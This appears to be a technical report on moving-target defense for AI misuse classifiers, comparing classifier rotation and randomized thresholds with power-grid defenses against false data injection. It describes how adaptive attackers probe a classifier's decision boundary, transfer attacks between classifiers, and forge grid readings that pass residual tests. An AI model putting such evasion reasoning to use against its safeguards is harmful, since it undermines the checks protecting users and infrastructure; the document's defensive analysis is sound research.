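# Rotating the decision boundary of a misuse classifier: its effect on adaptive attackers and its cost to benign users

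## Misuse classifiers, adaptive attackers and moving-target defense

A misuse classifier is a model that screens requests to an AI system, the system's replies, or both, and blocks those it flags as seeking or giving dangerous help, mainly with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI companies use these classifiers because training a language model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough by itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Attackers try different versions of a request until one gets through. A company could respond by changing the classifier at intervals, or by choosing among several at random, so that what an attacker learned earlier no longer holds. The idea comes from computer network security, and researchers have also developed it in detail for power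 grids, where changing the line settings can expose forged sensor readings.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Misuse classifiers differ in what they read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic later replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the request and reply together, because a reply can look innocent without the request. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this newer design, in which a probe (a small model that works from the language model's internal activations and uses little compute) screens all traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

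For each input x, the classifier computes a score s(x), for example between 0 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely harmful". The company picks a threshold τ, and the system blocks the input if s(x) is above τ and allows it otherwise. The decision boundary separates the inputs a classifier allows from those it blocks. Here it is the set of inputs whose score is exactly τ.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones in a day. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

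| Threshold τ | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 5% | 3 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 of 100 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.1% | 30 of 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier blocks. A missed attack is a harmful input that it allows. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 blocks 900 fewer harmless requests and allows 20 more harmful ones. Harmful requests are so rare that even at a 1% false positive rate, 1,000 of the 1,090 blocked requests are harmless.

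In practice, harmful and harmless requests overlap in score, so any threshold will block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through. Kramár and colleagues studied cyber misuse partly because harmful prompts in that area closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems.

Companies therefore tend to start by deciding how many false positives they can tolerate. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits, including a false positive rate of at most 5% on single-question conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares systems that all refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so none can look more robust merely by refusing more. The choice matters a good deal to users. An early Anthropic prototype, tuned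 for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic, while a retrained and recalibrated system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues found the extra refusals more noticeable on chemistry questions.

### What an attacker learns from "blocked" and "allowed"

An adaptive attacker uses the defense's response to each attempt to adjust the next one. Probing means sending many inputs to a classifier to learn where its decision boundary lies. The attacker usually sees only whether the system answered or refused, without a score or an explanation. Each attempt therefore gives the attacker at most one bit of information, which is the side of the boundary that input falls on.

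An attacker who learns only one bit per query can still choose each input to be informative. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that recent techniques can evade a classifier using only its final labels, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure comes from research on predictive models such as image classifiers. It could be quite different for a misuse classifier, because text is harder to vary smoothly.

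An attacker can also evade some classifiers without reconstructing the whole boundary. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that, for one broad family of classifiers, the number of queries needed for a near-optimal evasion grows only polynomially with the number of features. Copying the entire classifier takes more work. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review, estimates that it takes perhaps ten thousand queries or more, and orders of magnitude more for large neural networks. The review adds that random queries used for copying look so unlike normal use that a defender should notice them, even if the attacker spreads them over many automated accounts that send ten each.

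*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) shows that if a classifier can be learned efficiently, an attacker can also reverse-engineer it efficiently. This is a theoretical reason to doubt that a company could simply design a classifier that resists copying, since a company that trains its classifier from examples relies on the same learnability.

This gets worse for the defender over time. A fixed classifier always gives the same input the same answer, so an attacker can combine answers collected months apart to learn about one boundary. Attackers can also pool their findings, which lets a newcomer start where someone else stopped. Software has long had the same problem. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) observe in *Moving Target Techniques* that millions of machines may run identical copies of a popular program, and an attack that works on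 one copy will probably work on the rest.

### Moving targets in computer networks

Moving-target defense keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. NIST's glossary lists its purposes as raising the attacker's uncertainty, shortening the window of opportunity and making probing take more effort. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare it to the shell game, in which the operator shuffles three cups until the player loses track of the pea. They trace its roots to the fault-tolerant computing of the 1970s, when engineers ran several differently written versions of the same program. They date the field's growth from 2009, when a US federal research program on information technology took up the idea.

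Network engineers had obvious things to change: the address of each machine, the numbered port of each service, and the routes that data take between machines. If all of these stay fixed, an intruder can take time to study them before attacking. If the addresses change, the fixed list of addresses that a worm carries goes out of date.

Moving-target defense has limits, and several apply directly to classifiers. The defense needs many alternatives to move between. Changing routes is quick and easy, but Aydeger, Saputro and Akkaya (2018) note that the network's layout limits the number of alternative routes, so a persistent attacker can eventually map them all. The movement must also be hard to predict. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, argue that a deterministic pattern loses its advantage because an attacker with enough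 time will learn it. Finally, the defense must change something the attack depends on. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of changing numerical addresses, which doesn't help if an attacker can still use a machine's name to get its current address from the ordinary lookup service.

A defender who changes the system too rarely gives the attacker time to study it and break in before the next change. Changing it too often wastes resources, and Cho and colleagues warn that it also interrupts service for ordinary users. Some defenders make changes on a schedule, and others only when an alarm suggests an attack. The second approach uses fewer resources but depends on detecting the attacker.

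Moving-target defense can make a system less safe. Okhravi and colleagues describe an application that migrates between three operating systems, one of which has a flaw the attacker can exploit. Migration helps if the attacker has to keep control for a long time. But if a short break-in is enough, the attacker can wait until the flawed system is running, and the defender would be safer staying on a system without the flaw. Both cases occur in misuse. Sharma and colleagues worry most about a non-expert who needs detailed, correct answers at many steps of a long process, and a changing classifier might well interrupt that person. Someone who needs only a single answer has to encounter a permissive classifier just once.

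### Three ways to move a classifier

The most direct method is scheduled replacement, or rotation, in which the company swaps the deployed classifier for a different one on a schedule or after a set number of queries. Companies already replace a classifier when they have a better one, but with rotation they replace it even when the new one is no better, purely because it is different. The decision boundary is fixed between swaps, so whatever an attacker learns about it remains valid until the next swap.

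A randomized classifier picks one of several classifiers at random for each input, so the decision boundary never stays fixed for any period. An attacker whose input is allowed once learns only that at least one classifier in the pool allows it. If the system picks between two classifiers with equal probability, an input that one allows and the other blocks has a 50% chance of getting through on each attempt. The same is true of harmless requests, so a user may see the system refuse a question that it answered a minute earlier. Vorobeychik and Li showed formally that how much an attacker can still learn depends on how the defender randomizes.

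The company can also keep one classifier and shift its threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) analyzes this option as a game. In its example, an intruder guesses passwords on a server, and the defender chooses how many login attempts per second trigger an inspection. If the limit is fixed and known, the intruder guesses just below it. If the defender draws the limit at random, the intruder risks detection at any rate, and the risk rises with the rate.

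Let D(t) be the probability that the defender catches an attack of strength t, let r(t) be the attacker's reward if it goes undetected, and let p be the penalty for being caught. The attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − D(t)) · r(t) − D(t) · p,

which is positive as long as D(t) is less than r(t) / (r(t) + p). With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, the attack pays unless the defender catches it more than 83% of the time. With no penalty at all, it pays unless detection is certain. This matters for misuse classifiers, because a block that costs the attacker nothing more than another try is a penalty close to zero. A suspended account is a larger one.

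Lisý and colleagues computed the best strategies using error curves from a real intrusion detection system. When the defender commits to a random mix of thresholds and the attacker knows the mix, the defender's expected loss is 5% to 20% lower than with the best single threshold, and 15% lower on average, because the mix pushes the attacker toward weaker attacks. In the cases they describe most fully, the defender spends 13.5% of the time using a threshold so strict that its false positive rate is nearly 80%. The calculation counts those false alarms as a loss to the defender, with a weight the researchers chose. In a misuse classifier, they would be refusals of benign users' requests.

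Shifting the threshold also moves the boundary, but only in a limited way. It doesn't change any input's score, so an attack that scores below the strictest threshold in use always gets through.

For every defense of this kind, whether it protects a power grid, a spam filter or a language model, we should therefore ask how much of the attacker's knowledge becomes useless when the defense changes, and who bears the burden of the change. A grid operator can measure that burden from the cost of generating electricity. With a misuse classifier, much of the burden falls on people with harmless requests, who may not know that anything has changed.

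### Transfer

How much rotation hinders an adaptive attacker depends mostly on transfer, which is whether an attack built against one model also works on another. Suppose an attacker has collected 50 inputs that get past classifier A, and the company switches to classifier B. If B blocks all 50, the attacker has to start again, but if B allows 40 of them, the switch has made only 10 useless. An input that every classifier in the pool allows will keep working no matter how often, how fast or in what order the company rotates them.

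Attacks often transfer from one model to another. NIST cites several papers which found that different models trained for the same task learn intersecting decision boundaries, which makes transfer more likely. An attacker can develop an attack entirely on their own model and then try it on the real target. Rotation does little against this attacker, because they never relied on knowledge of the retired classifier.

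Misuse classifiers seem vulnerable to this problem. Two versions from one company will normally share a definition of what is dangerous, and probably much of their training data, so an example missing from that data may leave the same gap in both. Retraining does make some difference, however. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with the same design and training data varied considerably in quality depending on their random starting point, and they selected the best one. A company rotating through a pool of probes would have to deploy some of the weaker ones that this kind of selection discards.

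A defender could instead rotate between classifiers with different training data or different kinds of model, and attacks might then transfer less. But classifiers that differ more on attacks may also differ more on harmless requests near the boundary, so users who send those requests would get results that depend on which classifier is running. Rotation is worthwhile only if the classifiers differ much more on attacks than on other requests.

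## Power grids: changing line reactances to expose false data

In false data injection, an attacker forges a power grid's sensor readings so that the operator miscalculates the state of the grid and no alarm goes off. The operator can change the grid in a way that exposes forged readings without causing more false alarms on genuine ones. This is close to the ideal case for a moving-target defense, and researchers have worked out why it is possible, how large the change must be and what it costs.

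### State estimation and the residual test

A transmission grid consists of lines and buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers' loads connect. Nobody can observe the condition of the whole grid directly, so the control center collects meter readings every few seconds and computes the condition that best explains them. Engineers call this state estimation. Operators use the result to decide how much each generator should produce and to check whether the grid could keep running if a component failed, so a wrong estimate can lead to wrong commands.

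Most research on false data injection uses a simplified linear model of the grid, the DC power flow model. The unknowns in this model are the voltage phase angles θ, one for each bus. The power flowing along a line from bus i to bus j is

F = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x,

where x is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. If the reactance doubles, the same difference in angle drives half as much power. Only differences between angles matter, so the operator sets the angle of one bus to zero and estimates the others relative to it.

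Written for all the meters at once, the model is

z = Hθ + n,

where z is the list of readings, n is the measurement noise and H is the measurement matrix, which gives the dependence of each reading on each angle. As *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (2022) sets out, each line has its own row in H, and the reactance of that line fixes the numbers in the row. H therefore depends on which buses the lines connect and on the reactance of every line.

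A grid normally has many more readings than unknown angles. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a fully measured grid as having a meter at each bus and two on each line, one for each direction of flow. A grid with 14 buses and 20 lines would then supply 54 readings for 13 unknown angles. The operator can use this surplus to check the readings against each other.

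To do so, the operator first finds the angles that fit the readings best:

θ̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where the matrix W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The residual is the distance between the actual readings and the readings that these angles would produce:

r = ‖z − Hθ̂‖.

A bad data detector raises an alarm if the residual r is above a threshold τ. A broken meter's readings are usually inconsistent with those of the meters around it, which makes r large. Noise alone sometimes pushes r above τ too, so the operator chooses τ to give an acceptable false positive rate. This choice is more exact than it is for a misuse classifier. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, explain that if the meter errors are normally distributed, the squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution, so the operator can calculate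 the threshold for any false positive rate.

### Forgeries that leave the residual unchanged

Engineers designed the residual test to catch faulty meters, and for a long time they expected it to catch malicious readings too. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows H can get past it every time. The attacker decides on an error c to introduce into the estimated angles and adds a = Hc to the readings. The operator's best estimate then becomes θ̂ + c, and the residual is

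‖(z + a) − H(θ̂ + c)‖ = ‖(z − Hθ̂) + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hθ̂‖.

This is the residual the operator would have obtained without the attack. The forged readings agree with each other because they are what untampered meters would show if the angles had shifted by c. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it raises more alarms on genuine readings without making the forged ones easier to distinguish.

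The vectors that can be written as Hc form the column space of H, a flat surface inside the much larger space of all possible readings. Untampered readings lie on this surface, apart from noise, and a forgery goes undetected if it moves the readings along it.

The attacker must know H and be able to alter some meter readings. In a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one state variable by compromising only 10 meters. They also note that the configuration of a grid, which determines H, is generally not easy to obtain.

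Later work made the second requirement easier to meet. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) showed that the attacker needs only the column space of H, and can learn it by eavesdropping on sensor readings. Honest readings all lie close to that space, so a standard statistical analysis of enough readings recovers its directions. In simulations with 1,000 sets of eavesdropped readings, attacks built this way distorted the operator's estimate about as much as attacks built with full knowledge of H. On a grid with 118 buses, listening to about 2% of the sensors was enough.

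Unlike someone probing a misuse classifier, the eavesdropper learns from the grid's ordinary traffic and never has to test a forgery, so the operator has nothing to detect during the learning stage.

### Changing the matrix

A forgery of this kind works only while H stays the same, and the operator can change H by changing the lines' reactances. Distributed flexible AC transmission system (D-FACTS) devices are small units that hang on a transmission line and adjust its impedance on command. Utilities already install them to steer power away from overloaded lines and to reduce losses. In one earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, adjusting five lines of a 14-bus grid by up to 20% cut losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts. A limit of 20% in either direction is typical in this literature, although *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) reports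 values as high as 50%.

Suppose the operator changes some reactances, so that H becomes H′. The operator knows the new values and uses H′ for state estimation from then on. An attacker who hasn't noticed still adds a = Hc, and the new residual is

r′ = ‖(I − Γ′)n + (I − Γ′)Hc‖.

Here I is the identity matrix, and Γ′ is the matrix that replaces any set of readings with the nearest set consistent with H′. The first term comes from noise. The second is the part of the forgery that doesn't fit the new grid, and it is zero only if some error c′ satisfies Hc = H′c′, which means that the old forgery Hc also lies in the column space of H′. Such a forgery remains undetectable. This is the power-grid equivalent of transfer, and engineers can calculate it exactly.

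Even a large change in reactances can leave the attacker's knowledge valid. If the operator raised every reactance by the same percentage, H′ would be a multiple of H, so the two matrices would have the same column space and every old forgery would still work.

### Random perturbations

The first defenses of this kind changed the grid more or less at random. In *Topology Perturbation for Detecting Malicious Data Injection* (Morrow, Heine and colleagues, 2012), the operator looks for an attack already under way by making a known change to the grid, predicting how the readings should respond and treating an unexpected response as a sign of bad or malicious data. To stop an attacker from anticipating the change, the operator draws it from a large set of possibilities, which the researchers call a key space by analogy with cryptography. Davis, Morrow and colleagues (2012), in *Power flow cyber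 attacks and perturbation-based defense*, found that under certain conditions such probing can also locate the forged readings and give information about the altered values.

*Moving target defense for hardening the security of the power system* (Rahman, Al-Shaer and Bobba, 2014) uses random changes to prevent attacks. The grid operator randomizes both which meter readings go into the state estimate and the electrical properties of the lines. The attacker then has to guess both, and has less time to use what they have learned.

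A key space can be very large. According to Zhang and colleagues, Morrow's group found nearly 10,000 settings of a 14-bus grid that stayed within 20% of the original impedances and kept the effect on power losses within 1%. That makes the next setting hard to guess, but an attacker doesn't need to guess it if an old forgery still fits. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues conclude in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) that the early random designs could not guarantee any particular detection rate, and that their designers had not measured how the changes affected grid operation.

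### Four changes to a four-bus grid

Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, use a very small grid to show how a change can fail. It has four buses joined in a ring. Line 1 connects buses 1 and 2, line 2 connects buses 1 and 3, line 3 connects buses 2 and 4, and line 4 connects buses 3 and 4. The attacker knows the original H and has prepared two forgeries:

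- Attack 1 shifts the estimated angles of buses 2, 3 and 4 by one unit each.
- Attack 2 shifts the estimated angle of bus 4 by one unit.

The operator considers four changes, each of which alters one line's reactance by 20%. The example leaves out measurement noise, so any residual above zero reveals an attack.

| Line changed | Residual under attack 1 | Residual under attack 2 | Generator 1 (MW) | Generator 2 (MW) | Generation cost | Increase in cost |
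|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 350.00 | 150.00 | $11,500 | – |
| Line 1 | 2.82 | 0 | 337.37 | 162.62 | $11,626 | 1.1% |
| Line 2 | 2.87 | 0 | 340.51 | 159.48 | $11,595 | 0.8% |
| Line 3 | 0 | 2.87 | 348.62 | 151.37 | $11,514 | 0.1% |
| Line 4 | 0 | 2.82 | 345.95 | 154.02 | $11,540 | 0.3% |

The published table lists the cost for line 2 as 1.595 × 10⁴ dollars ($15,950), which must be a misprint. The other totals fit prices of $20 and $30 per megawatt-hour for the two generators, and at those prices the output listed for line 2 costs $11,595.

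Each change exposes only one of the two attacks. Attack 1 shifts buses 2, 3 and 4 equally, which leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the attacker has to forge flows only on lines 1 and 2. Changing line 3 or line 4 does not affect those flows. But if the operator raises the reactance of line 1 by 20%, the forged flow on line 1 implies a shift of 1.2 units, while the forged flow on line 2 implies a shift of 1. The readings from lines 3 and 4 cannot account for the difference, so the residual rises.

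Changing two lines may not expose every forgery. If the operator raised the reactances of lines 1 and 3 by 20% each, both prepared attacks would fail, but a forgery that shifted only bus 2 would succeed. Lines 1 and 3 meet at bus 2, so both forged flows would imply the same shift of 1.2 units, and the readings would be consistent.

The operator doesn't know which forgery the attacker has prepared, and the costs don't help with the choice, because changing line 3 is cheapest but would miss attack 1 completely. The operator therefore needs a way to compare settings by how many of the possible forgeries they expose.

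### Measuring the separation between old and new settings

Lakshminarayana and Yau define the effectiveness of a change as the share of old forgeries that the detector catches with probability above some level δ, such as 0.9. This share is hard to calculate directly because there are infinitely many forgeries, so they use the angle between the two column spaces as a substitute.

The smallest principal angle extends the ordinary angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. Take a vector u of length 1 from the column space of H and a vector v of length 1 from the column space of H′, choosing the pair that points most nearly in the same direction. The angle γ between the two spaces is then given by

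cos γ = max |uᵀv|.

If γ is 90 degrees, every direction in one space is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Lakshminarayana and Yau prove that no forgery built on H is then undetectable, and that no other setting has a higher probability of catching any given forgery. Real devices cannot change reactances nearly enough to reach 90 degrees. The researchers conjecture that larger angles are still better below that limit, and their simulations support this.

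By the definition above, the smallest principal angle is zero whenever the two column spaces share even one direction. Zhang and colleagues proved that the spaces can be fully separate only if the grid has at least twice as many lines as unknown voltage angles. The 14-bus grid used in the simulations has 20 lines and 13 unknown voltage angles, so the angles of up to 0.45 radians that Lakshminarayana and Yau report for it can't be the smallest principal angle. They were probably computing the largest one, which also fits an inequality they cite in support of their conjecture. The largest angle describes the forgeries that a change exposes best, so some forgeries can get through even when it is high. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), for example, still uses the smallest principal angle, under that name, as its main measure of effectiveness.

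The operator also has to consider cost. Without the defense, the operator regularly solves an optimal power flow problem, which means finding the generator outputs and reactances that meet demand most cheaply. The defense adds one requirement:

minimize the total cost of generation, subject to γ(H, H′) ≥ γ_min,

together with the usual constraints. Supply must match demand, and the lines, generators and D-FACTS devices must all stay within their limits. If C is the lowest cost without the requirement on the angle and C′ is the lowest cost with it, the relative cost of the defense is (C′ − C) / C. This can't be negative, since an extra requirement only removes options. The operator chooses γ_min, and a higher value buys more detection at a higher price.

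### Results on the 14-bus grid

Lakshminarayana and Yau tested the method on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a small grid with five generators. They placed D-FACTS devices on six of the lines and let each device change its line's reactance by up to 50%. They drew 1,000 random forgeries, each about 8% the size of the true readings, and simulated 1,000 sets of meter noise for each to estimate how often the detector would catch it. The detector's false positive rate was 0.05%.

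At an angle of 0.44 radians, the detector caught 97% of the forgeries with a probability above 0.95. Detection was lower at smaller angles, and the pattern was the same on a 30-bus grid.

For comparison, the researchers generated 500 random changes in the style of the earlier work. Fewer than 10% of them met the target of catching at least 90% of the forgeries with a probability of at least 0.9. Results varied widely from one random change to the next, so an operator relying on them would be well protected in some hours and hardly protected in others. The comparison somewhat favors the designed changes, which could use the full range of the devices, while the random changes had to stay within 2% of the optimal value, as in earlier designs that aimed to keep costs negligible. Part of the gap probably comes from this difference in size and would shrink if an operator made larger random changes.

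The 97% figure also depends on the attacker choosing forgeries at random. The operator could change the reactance of only six lines, so a forgery that doesn't alter the flows on those lines would go undetected under every setting. An attacker who knew where the devices were could look for such a forgery.

To estimate the cost, the researchers used hourly records of electricity demand in New York state on January 25, 2016, and assumed that the attacker's knowledge was one hour out of date. At 6 p.m., catching 80% of the forgeries with a probability above 0.9 raised the cost of generation by 0.96%, and catching 90% raised it by 2.31%. Going from 80% to 90% therefore added more cost than reaching 80% did, and the cost rose steeply as the share approached 100%.

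The cost also depended on the time of day. When demand is low, the lines have spare capacity, and the operator can change the reactances without changing which generators run. When demand is high and some lines are near their limits, changing the reactances may force the operator to use less power from a cheap generator and more from an expensive one.

### How often to change

The defense works only if the operator changes the reactances again before the attacker has learned the current ones. Work by Kim and colleagues indicates that an attacker needs about 500 to 1,000 sets of readings to get past the detector on a 14-bus grid. Lakshminarayana and Yau assume that readings must be 5 to 10 seconds apart to be different enough to be useful. From these figures, they conclude that learning takes on the order of a few hours and that changing the reactances every hour might be realistic.

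Collecting 1,000 readings at 10-second intervals takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes, but collecting 500 at 5-second intervals takes only about 42 minutes, which would leave an attacker some time in each hour to use a forgery before the reactances change again. This calculation favors the attacker because it treats the readings as independent. Demand on a real grid changes gradually, so consecutive readings are similar and each one adds less information. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) still cites the hourly interval as practical.

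Operators already adjust their grids more often than this, typically solving the optimal power flow problem every 5 to 10 minutes. Where D-FACTS devices are available, the solution can include new reactances. These routine adjustments provide little protection, however. In the New York simulation, the column spaces before and after an hour of ordinary changes were almost identical, because demand had not changed enough to require very different settings. An attacker's knowledge would have stayed useful from one hour to the next unless the operator made an additional, deliberate change.

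### Who pays

Changing the reactances does not alter the detector's false positive rate. If nobody has forged any data, c is zero, and only the noise term remains in the formula for the new residual. The operator uses the correct new matrix H′, so genuine readings fit it as well as they fitted H, and the same threshold gives the same rate of false alarms. The defense's only cost is an increase in the cost of generation.

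The main difference between the grid and a misuse classifier is that untampered readings are physically guaranteed to fit the new matrix, whatever setting the operator picks, whereas a harmless request is not guaranteed to score below a new classifier's threshold. A company that rotates its classifiers could recalibrate each one to hold the overall false positive rate steady, but the particular requests it blocks might still change.

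The cost of defending a grid is also easier to weigh against the benefit. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the defense to insurance: the operator pays a premium, whether or not anyone attacks, for protection against a large loss. Earlier research on similar simulated grids suggests that an undetected attack can raise generation costs by up to 28% and cause lines to disconnect.

At the 6 p.m. price of 2.31%, and with perfect detection, the defense would pay for itself in generation costs alone if attackers would otherwise be causing the full 28% increase more than roughly 8% of the time. That would be a very high rate of attack. The case for the defense therefore rests mostly on harm not counted in generation costs, such as damaged equipment and blackouts, and on the possibility that an undetected attack could continue for a long time. The researchers leave the decision to each operator, who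 has to judge how likely an attack is.

The premium excludes the cost of buying equipment. Lakshminarayana and colleagues treat installing devices and meters as a separate investment, which is small only if a utility already has D-FACTS devices for other purposes.

### What the defense depends on

These results hold under five conditions: the attacker's knowledge is outdated, the operator designed the new setting to differ from the old one in the right way, the grid has redundant measurements, the new setting is secret, and the attacker must avoid detection.

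Stale attacker knowledge is the condition that researchers most often assume and least often test. Zhang and colleagues expect an attacker to need hours or days to learn a new matrix, and *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* assumes that the operator changes settings faster than the attacker can learn them. *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits* (2026) models an attacker who knows only the original settings, and does not test protection against one who updates the forgery. The evidence from grids therefore mainly concerns attackers who adapt slowly, and would be much less informative about someone who could learn a new decision boundary within minutes of a change.

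The 4-bus example and the poor results of small random changes show why the separation needs to be designed. But an operator who solves the same optimization problem under similar demand will tend to arrive at similar settings, and Xiao and Weng warn that an attacker with partial or delayed knowledge could learn these patterns. They propose a generative model that produces many different settings for the same conditions, all with a good balance of detection and cost, so that the operator can vary the choice. This combines the unpredictability of the early random designs with the later requirement that every candidate be effective.

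Changing the reactances can expose false data only if the grid has redundant measurements. If it had exactly as many independent readings as unknown angles, some set of angles would fit any readings perfectly, and the residual would always be zero. A misuse classifier has no obvious equivalent of this redundancy. It computes a score from the text it receives, and there is usually no second, independent measurement of the user's intent that a disguised request would have to match.

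A grid operator can keep new reactance settings secret relatively easily. The operator sends only a few commands an hour to a small number of devices, so Lakshminarayana and Yau consider it feasible to encrypt these commands, even where encrypting every meter reading would be too expensive. The secrecy is temporary, since each new reading the attacker intercepts reveals a little about the new setting. It also gives no protection against an intruder inside the control center, a case that Zhang and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

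Finally, the attacker must avoid setting off the alarm, because a forgery that triggers it fails and may alert the operator to the intrusion. Trial and error is therefore dangerous, but Tian, Tan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hidden Moving Target Defense in Smart Grids* that the attacker can run the residual test privately, using the old matrix H on intercepted readings. If the readings no longer fit, the operator has changed something, and the attacker can wait and learn the new matrix before attacking. In a 3-bus example, changing one line by 10% gave the attacker a residual of 5.09, which clearly revealed the change.

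Tian and colleagues therefore designed changes that keep the power flow on every line the same. The attacker's private test then shows nothing unusual, so the attacker goes ahead with a forgery that the operator's detector is likely to catch. In their 14-bus simulations, the attacker always noticed arbitrary changes but noticed the hidden ones less than 10% of the time when the readings were noisy and demand was steady. When small, the hidden changes were less effective at exposing forgeries, because keeping the flows constant leaves the operator fewer settings to choose from.

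Changing the reactances has some value even if the attacker notices, because it delays the attack while the attacker learns the new values. If the operator always changes them again before the attacker finishes, the attacker keeps waiting. This reasoning assumes that a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, which a blocked request to a misuse classifier often doesn't.

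## Later grid defenses: noise, incomplete coverage and neural-network detectors

Lakshminarayana and Yau measured how well changing the reactances exposes randomly drawn forgeries. Later studies examined which forgeries survive every possible change, and how much protection remains when the meters are noisy. Researchers have also tried neural networks as detectors. These resemble misuse classifiers more closely than the residual test does, because their decision boundary comes from training instead of physics, and an attacker can look for inputs that fool them.

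### Forgeries that no change exposes

An old forgery escapes detection if it lies in the column spaces of both the old matrix H and the new matrix H′. Zhang and colleagues call this overlap the stealthy attack space. Its dimension is

2n − rank[H H′],

where n is the number of unknown voltage angles and [H H′] is the two matrices side by side. The dimension counts the independent directions in which the attacker can still shift the operator's estimate. It equals n if the operator changes nothing, and zero if the change exposes every old forgery.

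The rank can't be larger than the number of lines l, so at least 2n − l directions remain. On the 14-bus grid, which has 13 unknown angles and 20 lines, the attacker keeps 6 of the 13 directions even if the operator changes every line. Only three of the 41 test grids that come with MATPOWER, a widely used power-system simulator, have enough lines to avoid this problem.

This defense can never cover a bus with only one line. Suppose the attacker shifts the angle of such a bus by c, and the operator has raised the reactance of its line by 20%. The forged flow now implies a shift of 1.2c, but no other line runs to the bus, so no other reading contradicts it. In simulations with noisy meters, the detector caught forgeries at bus 8 of the 14-bus grid, which has a single line, about 5% of the time, the same as its false positive rate. A 145-bus grid has 453 lines, more than the 288 needed for full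 coverage, yet ten undetectable attack directions remained after Zhang and colleagues changed the reactance of every line. They attributed this partly to the grid's seven single-line buses.

Such a gap can raise the cost of generation. On a 30-bus grid, the researchers forged the readings at a single-line bus to make its customers' demand look twice as large as it was, and the cost rose by 1.85%.

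Other surviving directions are harder to exploit. On a 3-bus grid, one direction always remains, but a forgery along it has to shift two buses in an exact ratio that depends on the operator's secret changes. An attacker who doesn't know the new reactances would find that ratio only by luck. The attacker doesn't need to know them for a forgery at a single-line bus, or at a bus that none of the changed lines touches.

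### Which lines to change, and by how much

The choice of lines therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm adds lines one at a time, keeps those that remove a direction, and uses any leftover devices to reach new buses. With ten devices on the 14-bus grid, it reached 13 buses and left the minimum of 6 directions. Changing lines 1 to 10 instead reached only 8 buses and left 8 directions.

The size of a change has almost no effect on the number of directions that remain. The researchers tried 10,000 sizes of change on one line in each of six combinations of lines and found one exception, when lines 3 and 6 changed by the same percentage. In the standard layout of this grid, those are the only two lines at bus 3, so this is the same failure as in the four-bus ring, where equal changes to both of a bus's lines hid a forgery at that bus.

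When the meters are noisy, larger changes to the lines do make forgeries easier to detect. The researchers changed four lines by between 2% and 20%. Without noise, the detector caught more than 84% of the forgeries that involved buses on those lines; with noise, it caught more than 60%. It missed nearly all forgeries confined to the other buses.

The cost of changing a line's reactance depends on the line, the size of the change and its direction. Zhang and colleagues compared lines 2 and 4 of the 14-bus grid, where the five generators charge between $20 and $50 per megawatt-hour. Raising the reactance of either line made generation more expensive, and more so for larger increases, though the added cost was slightly lower for line 4. Lowering the reactance of line 4 had almost no effect on cost, while lowering that of line 2 raised it. An operator could save money by choosing line 4, but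 the comparison doesn't include how many forgeries each option would expose.

### Noise and the worst case

In a model without noise, any forgery outside the new column space leaves a residual above zero and triggers the alarm, so counting directions is enough. A real operator has to set the threshold high enough to tolerate noise, so a forgery that lies only slightly outside the new space may go unnoticed.

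*Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* works out how much protection remains. Measure everything in units of the noise, and suppose that a forgery of size a makes an angle θ with the new column space. The part that doesn't fit the new grid then has a squared size of

λ = a² sin² θ,

and the attack raises the average squared residual by λ. On a 14-bus grid with 54 readings and 13 unknown angles, the squared residual of honest readings averages 41, with a standard deviation of about 9. A forgery of size 10 adds about 15 to this if the angle is 0.4 radians, but only 0.25 if the angle is 0.05 radians. The detector has a fair chance of catching the larger increase and almost no chance of noticing the smaller one. A count of directions treats both forgeries as exposed.

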